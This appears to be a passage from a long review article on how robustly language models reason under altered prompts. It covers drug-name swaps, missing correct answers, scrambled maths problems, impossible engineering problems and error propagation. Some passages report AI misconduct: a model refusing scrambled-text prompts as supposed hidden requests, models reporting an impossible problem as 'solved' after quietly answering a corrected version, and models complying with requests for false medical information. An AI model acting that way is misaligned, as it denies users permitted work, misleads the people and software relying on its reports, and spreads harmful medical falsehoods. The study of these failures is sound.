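The third task is less fair because its prompt calls for weighing both the size of the difference and the p-value, while the reference list uses only the p-value. Gemini matched the list perfectly, perhaps by ignoring the size of the difference. GPT-5.2 shared only 5 of its 20 genes with the list, which may be because it followed the prompt.

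The same problem affects the comparison of wordings. Riasat calls the two prompts semantically equivalent, but one is an instruction to balance both kinds of evidence and the other is an instruction to go primarily by the size of the difference, so the list of genes should change. Gemini kept 3 of its 20 genes and GPT-5.2 kept 17. The models therefore responded differently to a new instruction, but this doesn't show that Gemini is fragile. Riasat concedes that the shift in emphasis may explain part of the result.

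Claude kept all 20, but its lists did not overlap with the reference on any task. When asked for a ranked list, it returned 20 gene names per run, none of which were in the table. Such a complete failure on a simple task might mean that the model never received the table properly, which is worth ruling out before drawing conclusions about its reasoning.

*Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (2025) made a more controlled change by varying the position of the disease-causing gene in a list of candidates. The average rank that the models gave the gene changed with its position. Reordering a list is a superficial change, so this is a real loss of robustness.

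*An auditable agentic pipeline for variant-to-gene prioritisation, validated against orthogonal functional evidence* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In 296 regions of the genome, the researchers attached each candidate gene's evidence to a different gene's name. The model still chose the first row, which had the strongest evidence but now carried another gene's name, in 231 to 238 regions, depending on the run. It chose the gene that had originally had that evidence in only 15 to 24. The model was evidently not just recalling famous genes. The row's position might explain some of this, but when the model saw only names, it chose the first one in just 67 to 84 regions.

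The same researchers reran their unaltered prompt four months later in case the company had changed the model. The model picked the right gene in 102 of 135 cases, compared with 105 to 109 earlier. The drop might be due to chance, but it is a reason to test originals and variants in the same week.

### Brand names and generic names

Medical exams mostly use generic names for drugs, such as ibuprofen, while patients often say Advil. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic names with brand names in two sets of exam questions, MedQA from the United States and MedMCQA from India. Physicians removed the questions in which the swap caused an error or an ambiguity. These are the scores of five of the models, before and after:

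| Model | MedMCQA (348 questions) | MedQA (378 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.5% → 86.5% | 90.2% → 88.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.5% → 79.9% | 85.7% → 83.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2% → 66.7% | 75.1% → 72.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 77.9% → 71.6% | 75.4% → 74.1% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 72.4% → 60.3% | 58.5% → 53.4% |

The models lost about 4 points of accuracy on average. Nearly all of them lost accuracy, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though it could explain some of the small drops. GPT-3.5 got 98% on the original MedMCQA questions, well above its successor GPT-4o, which suggests an error in the scoring of some of the commercial models. All of these models are now old.

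The larger models knew which brand and generic names go together, matching them more than 97% of the time in a separate quiz. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models had memorized the exam questions. They found text from 99% of the MedQA test questions in a large public training collection, against 34% for MedMCQA. But the losses were bigger on MedMCQA, the opposite of what one would expect if memorization made models fragile. Perhaps a model that has memorized a question still recognizes it after one word has changed, in which case contamination would make models look less fragile than they are.

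Rarity is another possible cause. In the same training collection, the median generic name occurs 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times.

Generic drug names also contain clues, because many have a standard ending for the class of drug, such as "-cillin" for penicillin antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, invented drug names with real endings, such as "dimicillin", and asked ten models about them. The models often described these as real medicines of the matching class, but did so less often when the ending was also invented.

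To find out how much models rely on endings for real drugs, Mo and colleagues compared the probability p of the correct description for the real name, for a made-up stem with the real ending, and for a name that is made up throughout:

affix score = (p(real ending only) − p(all made up)) / (p(real name) − p(all made up))

If the probabilities were 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.8 for dimicillin and 0.1 for a nonsense word, the score would be 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. The ending "-cillin" would then account for most of the model's apparent knowledge of ampicillin.

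They applied this to 653 drugs. In a multiple-choice test of OLMo 3, a small open model, the answers depended mainly on the ending of the name for 120 drugs and on the whole name for 115, and showed little sign of any knowledge for 384. The model chose the right description for 87% of the first group and 88% of the second, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two groups. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary from Ai2, the institute that makes OLMo, reports that answers seem to depend on the ending for 12–18% of drugs across two kinds of test.

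Inferring a drug's class from the ending of its name is sensible, since the World Health Organization standardizes many endings for this purpose. Errors arise when a model treats the inference as a fact about a particular drug, and Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes mixed up drugs with the same ending. Relying on endings might also explain part of the drop in performance with brand names, because "Advil" lacks the ending that marks ibuprofen's class.

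A model that can match a drug's brand and generic names may still fail to use that information. *When helpfulness backfires* asked models for false medical information that made sense only if a drug's brand and generic versions were different. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied in all 50 cases. However, failing to object to a bad request is different from making a mistake partway through a calculation.

### Irrelevant details about a patient

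*Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* adds medically irrelevant information to MedQA questions, or rewrites them in the style of hospital notes, including their abbreviations. Clinicians checked the changes. Across nine models, accuracy fell by up to 9.4%, and the irrelevant information lowered it the most.

As in school mathematics, distractors lower accuracy more than changes of style do. The losses are much smaller than in *GSM-Symbolic*, but the tests are not closely comparable. Exam descriptions of patients already contain irrelevant details, so models have had practice ignoring them, and the answer options limit the possible errors.

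### When the right answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a more drastic change in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*), replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions, writing out their reasoning each time.

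The reasoning models lost the fewest correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54, while Llama 3.3 70B went from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 18 and 25 answers each, but the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how many. The confidence intervals also seem to be based on 74 questions rather than 68, since every limit is a multiple of 1/74. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the large drops. DeepSeek-R1's loss of 6 answers is less certain, since an exact McNemar test would find it significant only if the model got no altered question right after missing the original.

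Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, repeated the test on a larger scale with 17 models, using 1,200 questions from each of three sources, or 400 for the two OpenAI models. On MedQA, with four wrong options and no written reasoning, five of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Right answer present | "None of the Above" is right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 65.0% | −25.5 points |
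| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 51.0% | −34.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 29.8% | −43.8 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.6% | 13.1% | −51.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 65.0% | +8.2 points |

GPT-5.2's score fell from 78.5% to 50.7% on harder cases from the *JAMA* series Clinical Challenges, with three wrong options. The model was among the best when Guo and colleagues tested it, but OpenAI has since released stronger ones. Asking models to write out their reasoning raised the average score on "None of the Above" questions by only 2 to 9 points, depending on the source.

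Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a model that truly reasons should do equally well on them, and a drop in accuracy suggests pattern matching. This holds if a model works out the diagnosis first and then looks for it among the options. But doctors and models can also answer an exam question by comparing the options and picking the best. That method fails when the right answer is removed, because the solver then has to judge that every remaining option is wrong.

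That is a harder task, and the results of Guo and colleagues allow an estimate of how much harder. With a single wrong option, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected it 92% of the time. If each further option carried the same independent risk, the model would reject all of them with probability 0.92ᵏ for k options:

| Wrong options | GPT-5.2, predicted | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-4o, predicted | GPT-4o, actual |
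|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (starting point) | 92.0% | (starting point) | 79.5% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 79.8% | 63.2% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 74.0% | 50.2% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 71.6% | 65.0% | 39.9% | 51.0% |

GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse than this simple model predicts, and GPT-4o did somewhat better. Much of the fall is therefore to be expected when a solver has to make several fallible judgements in a row.

Some of the altered questions may also have no clear answer. Exams often ask for the "most likely" diagnosis or the "best" next step, and when the best option is removed, the second best may still be defensible. Bedi and colleagues dropped 32 of their 100 questions after a clinician reviewed them. Guo and colleagues describe no such review, so if a similar share of their questions were doubtful, GPT-5.2's 65% could be close to the highest achievable score. Neither study reports how doctors score on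 the altered questions.

A model's tendency to choose "None of the Above" also affects its score. Llama 3.1 8B did better when that option was correct than when it had to find the real answer. Better medical reasoning does not easily explain this result, and the model may choose "None of the Above" readily whatever the question. Offering the option alongside the right answer would have shown how often each model picks it by mistake.

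Guo and colleagues also varied the phrase. On the Clinical Challenges cases, GPT-5.2 chose the designated answer about half the time when it was "None of the Above", but only 25% of the time when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". They treat the three phrases as serving the same function, since each avoids a wrong diagnosis. But "I don't know" would be an odd answer from someone who had confidently ruled out every diagnosis listed.

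They conclude that the gap between finding right answers and rejecting wrong ones widens as models grow. This holds within the Gemma and Llama families, but GPT-5.2 has a smaller gap than GPT-4o, and it chose "None of the Above" on the Clinical Challenges more often than any other model they tested.

Replacing the right answer therefore changes the substance of a question, so a 25-point drop on such questions isn't comparable to a 4-point drop from changing a drug name. The test still measures an ability doctors need, because the list of diagnoses someone types into a chatbot may omit the patient's actual illness. A model that always picks from the list will then be wrong, however well it reasons about the entries.

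## How fragile are the strongest current models?

Current models have solved major open problems in mathematics. Besides the unit distance problem, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also mentions a reported formalization in Lean, a proof-checking language, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

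Few of the tests described so far included the strongest current models, and earlier results hinted that weaknesses would persist. Hao and colleagues found that strong models still lose accuracy on rewritten Putnam problems, and de Zarzà and colleagues concluded, on thin evidence, that larger models are less stable. In newer tests, the best models lose little accuracy when only the form of a written problem changes, but most still sometimes fail on problems they can solve.

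### Scrambled competition problems

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* uses 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Software scrambles the text of each problem in 13 ways:

| Type | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| Substitution | "Not not" appears before numbers and adjectives, or words become their opposites or coded labels, with a glossary |
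| Mixing | A second problem alternates with the first, by line, by word or by character |
| Reversal | The sentences, the words, or the letters within each word run backwards |
| Grid | The text zigzags across several rows, runs around a rectangle, or snakes along the rows or columns |

If the letters of each word were reversed, the slope problem would begin "A kcolb sedils". For every alteration except the double negatives, the prompt explains in plain English how to decode the text. The model has to decode the problem before solving it.

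The researchers tested eight models and averaged each model's accuracy over 8 or 16 attempts per problem, so run-to-run variation doesn't inflate the losses as it would under an all-or-nothing rule. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The accuracy of two open-weight reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and Nvidia's Nemotron-7B, fell by 47% and 53%.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging characters. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to hide a forbidden request. Refusals are not reasoning errors, so Claude's score is poor evidence of how well it can solve these problems.

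The limit on response length may account for some of the open-weight models' losses. Each response could contain at most 32,000 tokens, and the researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong. When the text ran around a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved no problems, so many of its responses probably hit the limit. Qwen3-30B solved about 1% of the problems written in columns, but it wrote only 13,000 tokens on average. With that average, at most about 40% of its responses could have reached the limit, so most of its failures on these problems had another cause.

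### Is scrambling a superficial change?

Scrambling does not change the mathematics, and a patient person with pen and paper could recover every problem exactly, so the researchers argue that the difficulty stays constant. But scrambling is not a superficial change as defined here, because it adds a decoding step to the solution method.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show how much that stage can matter. It solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text snaked along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the same text snaked up and down the columns. The mathematics is identical, so the 34-point difference must come from the layout. To follow a column, a model has to pick out one character from each row, which is harder because it reads the row as tokens that may each contain several letters.

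Small decoding errors also add up. If a problem has 50 essential characters, such as digits and mathematical symbols, and a model copies each one correctly 99% of the time, it will recover all 50 only about 60% of the time. Otherwise, it may solve the wrong problem with no errors in its reasoning. Scoring the decoded text separately from the final answer would show how often this happens.

Of the 13 alterations, substitutions are the closest to a superficial change, and all eight models did relatively well on them. The open-weight models had the most trouble with reversed text and grids, so their results are better evidence of difficulty reading characters than of fragile mathematical reasoning. The small losses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini are more informative, because these models had to decode the text as well as solve the problem, and still succeeded nearly as often as on the original problems.

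### Several problems in one prompt

The same researchers ran a second test with no scrambling. They put several unrelated competition problems in one prompt, told the model to solve them all, and scored only the last one. In the whiteboard analogy, the board is still covered with working from the earlier problems when the model starts the last one.

All five open-weight models, which range from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when it came last in a sequence than when it appeared alone. The proprietary models held up better, but the cost of running them limited the comparison to a single problem against a sequence of four.

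The researchers attribute the decline to attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token has when the model computes the next one. In three of the open-weight models, 10% to 16.5% of the attention weight in the middle and later layers went to the first three problems and their solutions while the model was solving the fourth. They argue that future models should clear away finished work during a chain of thought.

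The drop in accuracy is good evidence that earlier work can interfere with later work, but the attention figures are weaker evidence of how. Three problems and their solutions can take up most of the text, so 16.5% of the attention may be a small share for them, and a model can give some weight to irrelevant text without getting the answer wrong. Models may also write less for each problem when they have four to solve, or run out of tokens before the last one, since even the higher limit of 128,000 tokens cut off some responses. Replacing the earlier problems with the same amount of unrelated prose would show whether earlier reasoning does more harm than other text.

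### Easy questions, many times over

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested models for consistency with 544 questions that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Others involve simple arithmetic or following a formatting rule. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and each family is built from one starting question.

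One common score, pass⁴, is the chance of being right on all four tries at a question. Another, pass@4, is the chance of being right at least once in four tries, which is 1 − (1 − p)⁴ if each try succeeds independently with probability p. Kelly and colleagues extend both scores to families of related questions. Their stricter score requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

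The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. All five scored 100% on the lenient family score, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict one (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Arithmetic explains much of the gap for the best models. A model with a 96% chance of being right on each try gets four in a row right 85% of the time, and one with a 98% chance does so 92% of the time. The strict score is therefore mostly a harsher count of the same few errors, not evidence of a second weakness. Because it combines repeated runs with variants, it also can't show by itself whether changing a question made the model less accurate. But it is useful to anyone who wants a model to work through a series of such tasks unsupervised, because a single mistake may spoil the result.

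These error rates do not apply to easy questions in general. A starting question qualified only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This selects for questions that models are known to struggle with, but also for some that a model got wrong by chance. A question that each of the five models gets wrong 1% of the time would have an 18% chance of producing at least one error in the 20 total attempts.

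Most of the remaining errors involve pictures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and increasing the models' reasoning effort, which usually means a longer chain of thought, helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Presumably a model that has miscounted the objects in a picture gains little from reasoning further about the wrong number. Azmi and colleagues likewise attributed most of GPT-5.4's failures on science problems to misread figures. If the 73% holds for a model that scores 97% overall, errors outside visual perception affect fewer than 1% of its answers.

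Models are also becoming more consistent on these questions. Frontier models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its launch in November 2026, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon to test LLM reliability*.

### Impossible engineering problems

A robust solver also has to notice when a small change makes a problem unsolvable. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair contains a valid problem and a version in which a single changed value or assumption makes the situation physically impossible. Two independent numerical methods confirmed every answer and flaw.

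In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. The valid version gives a gauge reading that matches this, while the impossible version puts the left end 2.84 mm below its starting position. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed, but every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

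OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra calculated the lift, pointed out the contradiction and chose "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and chose "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the reading without checking it.

Six of the 14 models show how far apart the results were. The valid problems in this table are a separate set of 25 from the same five areas of mechanics:

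| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.8 solved more of the valid problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected far fewer of the impossible ones, so a model that is better at solving problems isn't necessarily better at noticing when they are impossible. gpt-oss-120b rejected ten of the impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 of the 30 valid versions, each time only on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so its ten rejections aren't good evidence that it can tell when a problem is impossible.

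Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected all 30 impossible problems. A perfect score on 30 problems is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, but it fits poorly with the idea that models apply a familiar method regardless of the problem's details.

Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems between them. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and 11 went on to answer a corrected version. These replies are weak evidence of bad reasoning. Eight came from the beam problems, where an engineer might reasonably assume that the gauge was faulty and carry on. The danger is that other software could misread such replies. In five of the 11 corrected answers, the model explained the correction only in prose, so a program that read just the structured answer would have treated the original problem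 as solved.

### The same test a day later

Yang and Wang's repeat runs show that even a careful comparison of models can be unreliable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in another run about a day later with the same prompts. It solved 28 of the valid versions, against 29 before, so it had not become worse at mechanics. Either Anthropic had changed the model behind the same name, or its answers vary more than the first three runs showed. The first round had suggested that Opus 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at spotting flaws, but in the second round Opus 4.8 rejected 9, close to Opus 5's 12.

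The wording of the answer form had a larger effect. In the second round, Yang and Wang also ran a version that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. With this form, Opus 5 rejected all 30 problems instead of 12, and Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 instead of 9. Sonnet 5, whose run was cut short by a quota, went from rejecting none of 16 to rejecting 15. Most of these models could apparently find the flaws but needed a suitable way to report them, or a reminder to look. The box for "defect type" was a strong hint to check the problem, although the form did not explicitly tell them to.

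Yang and Wang caution that the new form also made models worse at solving valid problems. The number solved fell from 24 to 19 for Opus 4.8, from 29 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5, and from 11 to 7 of 16 for Sonnet 5. No single drop is convincing. Even if Opus 4.8, which had the largest drop, lost five problems and gained none, an exact McNemar test would give p = 0.06. The three drops together are suggestive, but Opus 5 improved from 28 to 30.

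### Large drops on single olympiad problems

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is a contest for AI systems that solve olympiad problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest, in which contestants must predict from a model's internal workings whether it will still succeed after a problem is changed. The organisers use templates to generate the new versions. To show that the templates can expose weaknesses, they list nine drops in score on individual problems, including these five. The last column is calculated from the listed scores, assuming that each percentage comes from ten answers, as the round figures suggest.

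| Model | Change to the problem | Accuracy before and after | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rephrased | 100% → 60% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% → 30% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Misleading edits by experts, same answer | 70% → 20% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5 | New setting | 60% → 10% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5 | Made unanswerable | 100% → 10% | 0.01% |

On that assumption, the only significant drops among the nine are the two on unanswerable problems. The other seven could be due to chance, especially since the organisers selected examples with large drops. Several of the models had also solved the original problem only 60% or 70% of the time, so they were already unreliable without any alteration. The list is useful for choosing problems to test further, but it does not show how much GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro loses on an average problem. Štefánik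 and colleagues plan to exclude cases where the model's success on the original is unstable, which should make their final results more informative.

### Are open-weight models more fragile?

The contrast between 3% and 53% in the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* could reflect model size as well as the difference between proprietary and open-weight models. The paper describes a "robustness gap" in favor of proprietary models and attributes it to the way developers train current open-weight ones. But the five open-weight models it tested have at most 120 billion parameters, and one of them, Qwen3-30B, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion for any one token. The paper did not test the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

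The engineering results suggest that a model's size and age matter. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none of the 25 harder problems and 11 of the 52 more standard ones. Haiku 4.5, a small proprietary model, did hardly better, solving none of the harder problems and 13 of the others. Both models date from 2025. Azmi and colleagues likewise found a larger difference in consistency between two open-weight Qwen models than between the better of the two and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

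These tests also do not support de Zarzà and colleagues' claim that robustness declines with model size. When a prompt contained several problems, open-weight models of every size did worse on the last one, and neither small nor large models had a clear advantage. Someone choosing a model would learn more from testing its consistency on their own kind of problem than from its size or licence.

### How can a model prove theorems and still be inconsistent?

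A model can perform well at its best and still be unreliable. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) distinguishes which questions a model can answer in at least one wording from how dependably it answers each of them. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 questions and tries each one five times, it would solve about 99 at least once but only about 8 every time.

GPT-6 Sol, a sister model of GPT-6 Astra, attempted Yang and Wang's 25 valid problems in three runs. It solved 24 at least once but only 16 every time. A model with an 86% chance of solving each problem on each run would get almost the same result. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in all three runs. After one run, the difference between the two models' scores was not statistically significant.

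The tests also draw on different skills. Most errors on Google's exam involve looking at pictures, which matters little in a written proof. A model that miscounts mugs in a picture can therefore still be strong at number theory.

An open problem in mathematics needs only one correct proof. If a system finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and proof-checking software such as Lean can reject the failures. Someone who asks the same system the same question only once has a 99% chance of getting a wrong answer.

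## How does one wrong step affect the steps after it?

In the sliding-block problem, using the cosine instead of the sine in the first step changes the answer from 10 m to 17.3 m, even if every later step is valid. Researchers call it error propagation when a mistake carries into later steps.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, distinguish three kinds of faulty step:

| Type of error | What happens | In the slope problem |
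|---|---|---|
| Local | The inputs are right but the calculation is wrong | h = 5 × cos 30° = 4.33 m |
| Propagation | The calculation is right but an input is wrong | d = 4.33/0.25 = 17.3 m |
| Restoration | The calculation is wrong but the result is right | d = 4.33/0.25 = 10 m |

The last kind can happen if a model remembers the answer and writes it down whatever the working says.

### A simple model

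Suppose a solution has n steps, each step is right with probability p regardless of the others, and any error makes the final answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99, a 100-step solution succeeds 37% of the time, and with p = 0.999 it succeeds 90% of the time.

The same formula gives the number of steps H that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p

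For a 50% success rate, the longest feasible task, H, is 69 steps when the per-step accuracy, p, is 0.99 and 693 steps when p is 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests understate progress. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to the score on a one-step test but makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

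This model leaves out repair. Let e be the chance that a step takes a correct solution off track, and r the chance that a step puts a wrong one right again. If sₙ is the chance of being on track after n steps, then

sₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)sₙ + r(1 − sₙ)

After many steps, sₙ settles at a constant value s. Putting s on both sides of the equation and solving gives s = r/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the solution runs for an average of 100 steps before an error and takes an average of 5 steps to recover, so it is on track 100/105, or 95%, of the time. After 100 steps, the chance of being on track is therefore 95%, compared with 37% without recovery.

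Dziri and colleagues derive the same limit, but their conclusion is pessimistic because they assume that a model recovers only by chance. If e is 0.01 and the chance of recovery is 0.0001, the long-run share of time on track is about 1%. That assumption is reasonable if each step uses only the previous result, since a model can't tell from the number 4.33 alone that it should have been 2.5. But a language model can also read the original problem, so it can calculate the height again.

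### The evidence from 2023

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. After further training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 solved almost all problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones.

They also compared each step of the models' working with the correct calculation. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors, which they take as a sign that the models could perform individual steps but not combine them. However, any solver that makes occasional mistakes and never repairs them will produce this pattern. If each step depends on the one before, one local error in the third of ten steps causes seven propagation errors.

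Some wrong steps did not lead to a wrong final answer. For multiplications of a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect memorization. Whatever the cause, the written steps can't have fully determined those answers, so counting wrong steps would not have predicted which answers were wrong.

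### Why real chains of thought differ from the model

The simple model assumes that errors are equally likely everywhere. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that most tokens carry almost no risk because grammar and the preceding text determine them, while a few key tokens carry nearly all of it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore uses two error rates, which for a text of n tokens with k key ones gives

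chance of no error = (1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e₁ is the error rate for key tokens and e₂ the much lower rate for the rest. In the slope problem, the choice between "sin" and "cos" is a key token, and most of the words around it are not. If a 1,000-token solution has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the others are safe, it has an 82% chance of containing no error. With a 1% error rate on every token, the chance would be 0.004%.

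Another common assumption is that the next step depends only on the current state of the solution. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes this assumption to calculate how long a chain of thought can safely be. In one of its examples, each of 12 steps has a 3% error rate, which gives a 69% chance of success if no errors are corrected. The paper acknowledges that real models read the whole preceding text. This can help because earlier correct information remains available, but earlier mistakes remain too.

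### Do errors lead to more errors?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model already had the method and all the facts it needed, so the task tested only whether it could keep carrying out the method.

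The models had to answer directly, without a chain of thought. Nearly all got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping track of the total.

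The researchers also scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure, which excludes inherited errors, still fell as the conversation went on, so the models were making new errors more often.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with records containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the record had no errors, so the length of the conversation must have been part of the problem. Earlier problems in the same prompt similarly lowered open-weight models' accuracy on the last one. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record. But accuracy fell for models of every size as the share of errors rose.

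Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because a model trained to continue text plausibly may continue a list of wrong totals with another wrong total. Because they set the error rate themselves, the experiment is good evidence that the errors caused the decline. They also read descriptions of failed attempts by AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence, since an agent can repeat a failed search for other reasons.

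### Are reasoning models immune?

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Sinha and colleagues conclude that reasoning fixes self-conditioning, and they offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task rather than continue the text. Alternatively, the models may have been less exposed to their mistakes, because the conversation no longer contained their earlier chains of thought and their new ones did not refer back to earlier answers.

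The second explanation would limit the finding, because a model that ignores its previous answers is unaffected by errors in them but can still read a mistake in the middle of its current chain of thought. The experiment did not test that case. For models without reasoning, removing older turns from the conversation also reduced the effect, which is consistent with the idea that exposure to earlier errors matters.

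*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) examines long model answers made up of many separately checkable items. In most tasks, an item was less likely to be right if more of the earlier items were wrong. This was also true of reasoning models, though they made far fewer errors overall.

That is a correlation, however. If a question is hard for a model, both the early and the late parts of its answer will tend to be wrong, even if the early mistakes do not affect the later ones. The results are therefore compatible with those of Sinha and colleagues, and it remains uncertain whether a reasoning model's errors make later mistakes in the same answer more likely.

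Reasoning did greatly increase the number of steps a model could complete in one reply. Without a chain of thought, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest sum that each reasoning model could get right at least 80% of the time. The last column uses the simple model to convert this into an error rate:

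| Model | Steps completed | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These rates exclude any errors a model corrected before giving its total. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The steps in adding numbers are also unusually uniform, so the rates don't apply to a physics derivation, where one step may be far harder than the next.

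### The dispute over long puzzles

A better-known experiment suggested that reasoning models break down completely on long problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that shares several authors with *GSM-Symbolic*, tested models on four puzzles of adjustable length. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and eight take 255.

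Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger puzzles. Near that point, the models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that these results came from the test's design. A full list of moves for a large puzzle can exceed a model's output limit, and some models stopped early with a note that they were avoiding an overly long answer. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this with high accuracy, but Lawsen describes the test as preliminary and doesn't give the number of attempts.

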